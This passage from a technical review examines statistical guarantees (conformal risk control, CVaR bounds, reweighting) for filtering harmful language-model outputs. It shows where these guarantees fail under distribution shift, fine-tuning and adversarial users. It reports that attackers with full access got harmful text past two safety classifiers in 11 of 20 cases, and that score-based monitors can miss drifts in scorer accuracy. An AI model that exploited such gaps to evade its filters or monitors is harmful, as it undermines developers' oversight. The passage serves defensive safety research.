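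The "human" scores for these responses came from Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, rather than from people. The automatic scores came from a version of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on unrepresentative data. The experiment therefore tests the statistical method, not whether the scores match people's judgement. It also split the prompts at random, and Chen, Shen and colleagues say that the guarantee may fail if the prompts change.

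The same group addressed changing prompts in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The filter's threshold now changes after every response:

new λ = old λ − γ(z + max(loss − z, 0)/β − limit).

This is the update from conformal decision theory, with Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression for CVaR in place of the loss. A second rule adjusts z, the threshold in that expression. For any sequence of prompts, the CVaR of all losses so far exceeds the limit by at most an amount that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

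The excess shrinks slowly. For the experiment's settings (a tail fraction of 15 percent and a limit of 0.1), the paper's constants give an excess of more than 0.15 after 10,000 responses. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2.3 million responses. In the experiment itself, the CVaR stayed close to the limit, even when toxic responses became more common.

A threshold fixed after the first 1,000 prompts also stayed within the limit, but it was far too strict. The simulated change selected responses with high automatic scores, which a fixed filter blocks anyway. A harder test would have made toxic responses with low automatic scores more common. The method also needs the true harm score of each response, and few services could have people rate everything their model writes.

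### Choosing instructions for a chatbot

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) certifies the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each user's message. One test compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries. To pass, a prompt had to give 95 percent confidence that at least 92.5 percent of responses would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. On new queries, the system prompt with the highest helpfulness score failed to meet this limit, while the most helpful prompt that had passed the check met it.

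They also corrected a bound for a change of users. They had 40,000 scored queries from ordinary conversations and 38,961 unscored ones from people who had deliberately tried to provoke harmful responses. The correction works as follows:

1. The developer uses a classifier to estimate each query's likelihood ratio, with a confidence interval.
2. The developer keeps each scored query with a probability proportional to its ratio, so the remaining queries resemble the second collection. If the highest ratio is 20, about one query in 20 remains.
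3. The developer computes the bound from these queries and widens it to allow for errors in the ratios.

For the median toxicity of responses to the second collection, the uncorrected bound was 0.00078 and the corrected one was 0.01541. The measured median was 0.00083, so the uncorrected bound was slightly too low, and the corrected one was valid but almost 19 times the measured value. A median also doesn't measure how toxic the worst half of the responses are, which is what matters for a CVaR limit.

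### New users, deliberate attacks and updates

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested bounds for language models that answered questions, classified text or extracted names, and declined to respond when a reliability score fell below a threshold. When the threshold was set on one dataset and the test questions came from another, the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 cases. Adaptive conformal inference also failed in 14 cases, at every step size tested. Its update counts a refusal as zero error, so the average over all questions can meet the target while too many of the answers given are wrong.

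These were task errors, not harmful responses, but Kotte's explanation applies to both. Let μ be the error rate without refusals and α the permitted rate among the answers given. If the system answers a share p of prompts, then μ can be at most αp + (1 − p), even if every refusal prevents an error. The share of refusals must therefore be at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α).

If a model would respond harmfully to 20 percent of a new group's prompts and the limit is 1 percent, it must refuse at least 19 percent of the group's prompts. A filter calibrated on a group with few prompts that lead to harmful responses may refuse far fewer.

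**Users who search for failures.** *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured attacks on the classifiers that score harm, not on a language model. An attacker with full access to two classifiers got harmful text past both in 11 of 20 cases, while two simpler kinds of attack succeeded in 1 and 3.3 percent of attempts. Like the win rates of the Go adversaries, these figures apply only to the attackers tested.

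**Later fine-tuning.** Further training changes P, as any policy update does. Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare a model's responses to 100 new prompts before and after their safety training. GPT-4 rated the new response less harmful for 85 prompts and more harmful for 7. Training that reduces harm overall can still increase it for some prompts. If a filter was calibrated on the old model, its bound is not guaranteed to hold for the new one.

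A developer can cause a similar change without any training. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a new prompt template that asked the model to reason step by step raised the error rate to 0.203, about twice the permitted 0.10. Recalibration with a few hundred labelled examples reduced it to 0.067.

### Errors in the harm score

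A bound on a harm score limits harm only to the extent that the score measures harm accurately. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified 95.62 percent of responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.54 and 85.88 percent in the next two, after the team added prompts that caused failures. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, one learned safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on test data from a different distribution.

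Suppose 2 percent of a model's responses are harmful and a filter blocks 90 percent of those, so users see harmful text in 0.2 percent of cases. If the filter blocks only 45 percent of the harmful responses to a new group, that figure rises to 1.1 percent, although the language model is no worse. A developer who measures the result with the same classifier will miss these failures too.

Leong also tested a monitor that compares recent harm scores with earlier ones. It detected 86.8 percent of simulated changes, after about 40 prompts on average. But because it only compares scores, it can miss a change in their accuracy.

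A developer can certify the scorer itself. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does this for language models that judge responses, including responses to attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The bound covers further attempts only if they come from the same distribution, a limitation the paper states.

### What reweighting can correct

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for different users if only the mix of prompts changes and the old collection contains every kind of prompt they write. The developer must also estimate the likelihood ratios, which is hard for text. The classifier used to estimate these ratios usually works with embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For three of the four safety classifiers that Leong tested, the ratio classifier could tell old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every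 old prompt received the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting. Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised coverage by 20.5 and 33 percentage points for two safety classifiers. Leong measured this for only one type of change.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove that if the developer knows only an upper bound on the likelihood ratio, no general method can reliably certify both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of prompts answered, however much data is available. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified 583 when given the true ratios and 8 when it had to estimate them, and none of these certificates was wrong.

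*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) improved coverage on exam questions from new subjects by using simpler weights, based on how similar each old prompt is to the new one. These weights may add little if the developer learns the true score after each response. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) found that methods that use this feedback to update the threshold met their long-run target on drifting prompts, with or without similarity weights.

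Reweighting can't correct for users who search for failures, because their prompts may have been very unlikely to appear in the old collection, and they can change their approach after each recalibration. The correction by Zollo and colleagues worked on a fixed collection of past attempts. That is a useful test, but it doesn't bound how often new attempts will succeed.

A developer who fine-tunes a model can calculate exact importance weights, as in conformal policy control, but the weights become extreme for long responses. With the step ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 from the earlier example, 6,000 recorded responses of 500 tokens (words or parts of words) are about as informative as 41 responses from the new model. Running the new model on the old prompts and scoring its responses is usually better, though a robot's developer often can't safely run a new model this way.

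Accounting for errors in the harm score requires new human ratings if the scorer becomes less accurate on the same kind of text, or if people's views of what is harmful change. Reweighting old ratings does not help, because they contain no information about either change.
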